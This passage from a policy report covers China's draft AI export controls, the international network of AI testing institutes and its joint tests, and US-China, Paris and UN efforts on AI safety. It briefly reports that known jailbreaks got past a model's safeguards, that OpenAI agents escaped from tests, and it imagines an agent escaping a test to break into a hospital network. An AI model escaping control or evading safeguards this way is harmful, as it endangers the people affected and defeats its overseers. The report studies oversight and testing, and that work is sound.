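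The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead regulates generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, under rules that it and six other agencies issued in 2023. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The rules also cover illegal content and training data. If a foreign service breaks them, the CAC can have it blocked in China. But the rules do not apply to a developer that offers nothing to the Chinese public, so they would be of little use against a company that sold its model weights only to foreigners.

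The same model can therefore face two unrelated checks. For Kimi K3, the CAC would check what the model tells users in China, while the commerce ministry would check who receives its technology abroad. Approval from one would not replace a licence from the other.

The work of the CAC and the commerce ministry could overlap on training data. The CAC assesses companies that want to send important data abroad, and under the draft the ministry would need to know whether a developer had trained its model on such data. It would be sensible for the agencies to share their findings, but the announcement gives the CAC no role and does not say who would check a developer's claims.

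China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, can also stop technology from leaving the country by blocking a company's sale. In 2025 the company behind Manus, a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong reports that Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and that in April 2026 the commission's foreign investment review office prohibited the deal, despite the company's move to Singapore. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal. Under the October announcement, a company in this position would also have to register before a foreign buyer took control of any listed technology in China.

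### Security, Washington or a commercial lead

The ministry's main stated reason for the controls is security. Its spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. Security explains the entries on hacking and sensitive data well. It explains the parameter limit less well, since a large model can be harmless, and it does not explain the inclusion of solar technologies.

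The ministry also calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. In answers reprinted by Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, the spokesperson cites repeated revisions since 2001. JETRO counts the July 2025 revision as the fourth. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began drafting the latest revision in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part said the ministries had adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

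The procedure is routine, but it can still serve a political purpose. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the same two ministries added content-recommendation technology to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include TikTok's algorithm in a sale.

Some analysts see the new draft as another response to the United States and its allies. Chan quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who links it to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies. The timing gives this view some support, since the talks in Beijing began in June, the month of the order against Anthropic. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) also described both governments as tightening their hold on frontier AI. The draft's compute threshold of 10^26 operations and its exclusion of published weights match the American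 control on model weights that BIS announced in January 2025.

Those similarities could equally mean that Chinese officials copied a convenient approach, as the ministry implies by citing international practice. A retaliatory measure would probably have restricted American customers' access to Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) carries a Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access, but the draft does not restrict API access. The draft also came a month after the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

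The ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025, so a country's membership would affect how Beijing treated it. Yuyuan Tantian therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts China's measurable standards with American rules that sort countries into friends and rivals.

The draft's details are most consistent with protecting a commercial lead. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which is a test of competitiveness rather than danger. The top-ten condition is similar. Companies could still sell most products made with the listed technologies, and AI developers could sell access to their models, so China would keep the export income while making the know-how harder to acquire. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV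 for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, as saying the catalogue can stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technologies.

Automatic licences for open-source releases are the main evidence against reading the draft controls as an attempt to protect China's lead, because a country that only wanted to do that would not let companies give their best models away. But free models have helped Chinese developers win users abroad, and the ministry may think that gaining more of them matters more than keeping the models secret. It will have more reason to reconsider the automatic licences if Chinese models overtake American ones.

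## AI safety institutes and government pledges

Applying China's draft controls would require measuring how well an AI agent splits up a task and deciding which ten models are the most capable in the world. Other governments have set up AI safety institutes to make such measurements. Ten institutes and government offices belong to an international network that compares test methods, but only one member, the EU's AI Office, can punish a company based on test results. Heads of government have also started to make each other promises about AI risks, so far with few details and no penalties.

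### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, a group of governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and their network first met in San Francisco that November. According to ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the network's founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They described themselves as technical organisations.

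Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At a meeting in San Diego that December, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the network's new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network kept its ten members, and Britain became its coordinator.

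The network's new name describes a narrower job. The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay, because the Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety. Scientists can agree on how to measure how much a model helps a hacker without agreeing on how much help is too much. Regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the network does not try to answer that question.

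In 2026 the network's members met in Seoul to continue working on common practice, and they have published a best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. China is not a member, but members can still test many Chinese models because anyone can download the weights.

### Britain, the United States and the EU

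The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests models, develops test methods and publishes research. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot delay a release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no power to regulate, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but after the department's letter to Anthropic in June, developers have reason to stay on good terms with CAISI.

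Lutnick also gave CAISI the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Office, its partner in the network, enforces the kind of law he had in mind. The two can still work together on test methods, since American companies would rather satisfy one common test than several different ones, but they are less likely to agree on what should happen to a model that performs poorly.

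The AI Office is unusual because it tests models and, since August 2026, has also had regulatory power over them. The other members can share their test methods with it more easily than their evidence.

### Three joint tests

The network's first three joint exercises were as much about the testers as about the models.

| Date | Models | Subject | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and ability in several languages | US, UK, Singapore |
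| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | All except the US |
| July 2025 | Several, some with published weights and some without | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | All except the US |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presents the first exercise as a proof of concept for international testing. Consistent results are hard to achieve across laboratories. Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and report different scores because they used different instructions, different settings for how random the model's answers are, or different rules for marking partly correct answers.

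Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and a language model both marked the answers.

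The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The language model's reliability in grading answers also varied with both, which matters because testers increasingly use models to grade answers when there are too many for people to read. The exercise also showed that literal translation is not enough, since a request that sounds threatening in English may sound odd or harmless in Telugu.

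In the third joint testing exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants focused on problems of method and did not rank agents as safe or unsafe.

A small calculation shows why method matters so much for agents. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice server on each independent attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is:

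1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent

One institute could correctly report that the agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and another that it succeeds 65 per cent of the time, if the second allowed it more attempts. The higher figure may be the better guide to the danger, because an attacker can usually try again. But a regulator can only compare two agents if the testers allowed them the same number of attempts, and the same time and tools.

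### What a regulator could do with common tests

A regulator that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe in its country's language must currently build its own test, pay someone else to build one, or trust the developer. If countries shared a testing method, a Kenyan agency could repeat in Kiswahili a test that Singapore had run in Malay and see whether the safeguards were weaker. It could also reuse another country's results if Kenyan law accepted them as evidence.

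Common tests could also shorten disputes such as the one over Fable 5, in which Anthropic ran its own comparison with weaker models. If the company and the government had already agreed on the tasks and how to score them, an institute outside the United States could have repeated the comparison within days. The government could still have imposed its order, but it would have had to explain why the result did not change its decision.

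Legislators could also use common tests. A law could name a test, its version and the number of attempts allowed, instead of relying on training compute or on success rates for unspecified tasks.

If regulators used safety tests for enforcement, developers would train their models to pass them. Testers can keep some of the questions secret to prevent this. But a company facing a fine will want to see the questions so it can challenge the result, and a court may well let it. Secret questions therefore suit voluntary testing better than enforcement.

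### Access by agreement

Most institutes can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes together tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

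The two institutes published their findings in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Their agreements therefore allowed them to publish an unflattering result, at least in that case, but not to delay the release.

An institute's agreement with the developer and its own caution limit what it publishes. The developer will want to protect trade secrets, and the institute may withhold test questions that developers could train on or details that could help an attacker. Readers therefore tend to get a summary, and cannot easily tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

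A company that declines to take part does not break British law. The institute can still test the public version after release, but it cannot see how the model behaves without its outer safeguards, and it may break the terms of service by attacking the product. Models with published weights are the exception. CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 without needing the company's cooperation to obtain the weights.

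In the EU, the Commission can fine a company that refuses the AI Office access to a general-purpose model. This makes it harder for the network of AI safety institutes to share test results. If Anthropic voluntarily gives the British institute an early model in confidence, and the institute passes the results to the AI Office, Anthropic may have supplied the evidence for its own fine and would probably share less next time. The British institute therefore has good reason to share its methods freely but its confidential findings only with the company's consent, even when the findings could help the AI Office.

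### The US-China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House referred to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council referred to an "AI Dialogue".

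On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

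The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

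EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. The company would have to notice and tell the federal government. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, knowing a warning may reveal what the model can do. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but that office has no known role in the channel.

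A warning from the US government could stop the Chinese government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate American attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. That is a sensible aim for a channel between rivals, and much easier to achieve than joint regulation.

### The Paris Call

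The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone soon joined. According to Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

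*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories include two of the leading American developers but neither of the governments with the most control over frontier AI.

The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains promises on three subjects:

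- Evaluation: the signatories will develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository of test materials.
- Responsibility: developers will disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and will build ways to shut down models under their control.
- Warnings: governments, companies and researchers will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

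The Paris Call's promise about shutdowns covers training and internal use. The EU AI Act does not clearly cover them, since lawyers dispute whether it applied to the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped. But unlike the Act, the Paris Call carries no fines.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with their existing arrangements. A company could refuse an institute access and still claim to have kept its pledge. The signatories will only explore whether a new cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the French group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power.

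The text recognises that the network of institutes can help make test methods and results easier to compare. If members start to publish in a standard format, that would help regulators in countries with no testers of their own.

### The UN appeal

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown co-hosted by the UN and Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to start work on a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year, with credible and independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), his proposal includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot afford this work.

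The UN can offer nearly every country a place, which the institutes' network and the Paris Call do not. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Most of them will use models made elsewhere and have little ability to respond when one causes harm. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

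Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of the sale. A country with a large market might get such a term, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have trouble getting it alone. This is a good reason for small countries to negotiate together.

Governments did not negotiate an agreement in Bridgetown, and the framework would not bind them. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill said beforehand, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He said countries could use it to build their own safety systems. This seems unlikely to provide the independent oversight that Guterres wants. An overseer needs access to models and their developers, and most of the leading developers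 are in the United States and China. Unless those governments require access, a UN body would depend on voluntary agreements, as the British institute does.

Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

### Groundwork for binding rules, or a substitute?

Supporters of technical cooperation say that governments must be able to measure AI systems before they can regulate them. The EU, for example, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because companies lacked technical standards to follow. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes Guterres's broader argument that "safety travels with the technology" if governments share test methods and settle who is responsible for harm.

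Banking offers an encouraging but limited precedent. Since 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has agreed on standards for how much capital banks should hold. The committee cannot impose them, but many countries have written them into law. Most of the committee's members could put the standards into effect because they already had power over banks at home. Most members of the AI network have no comparable power, so a legislature would first have to give it to them or to another agency.

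Critics argue that voluntary measures let governments appear active while they avoid passing laws. A company that signs the Paris Call can point to it when a legislator proposes mandatory testing. In September, Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Access agreements can also discourage legislation, because an institute that relies on a company's goodwill may be reluctant to recommend a law that the company opposes.

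Neither argument fully fits the record so far. The EU adopted the AI Act before the network existed, so it did not need common tests to pass a binding law, but it needs them now to apply it. In the United States, the Commerce Department used compulsory powers against Anthropic despite a policy of voluntary review. Common tests could have supplied part of the published standard that the department lacked.

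Technical cooperation is therefore worth having even if it never leads to a treaty, but it is a poor reason to delay legislation. Macron suggested a way to connect the two when he told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. France could not easily do that alone, because it shares a market and an AI law with 26 other countries. The EU would have to turn phrases such as "where appropriate" into duties that a company could break, and Google and Meta, which have not signed, would have to follow those duties too.
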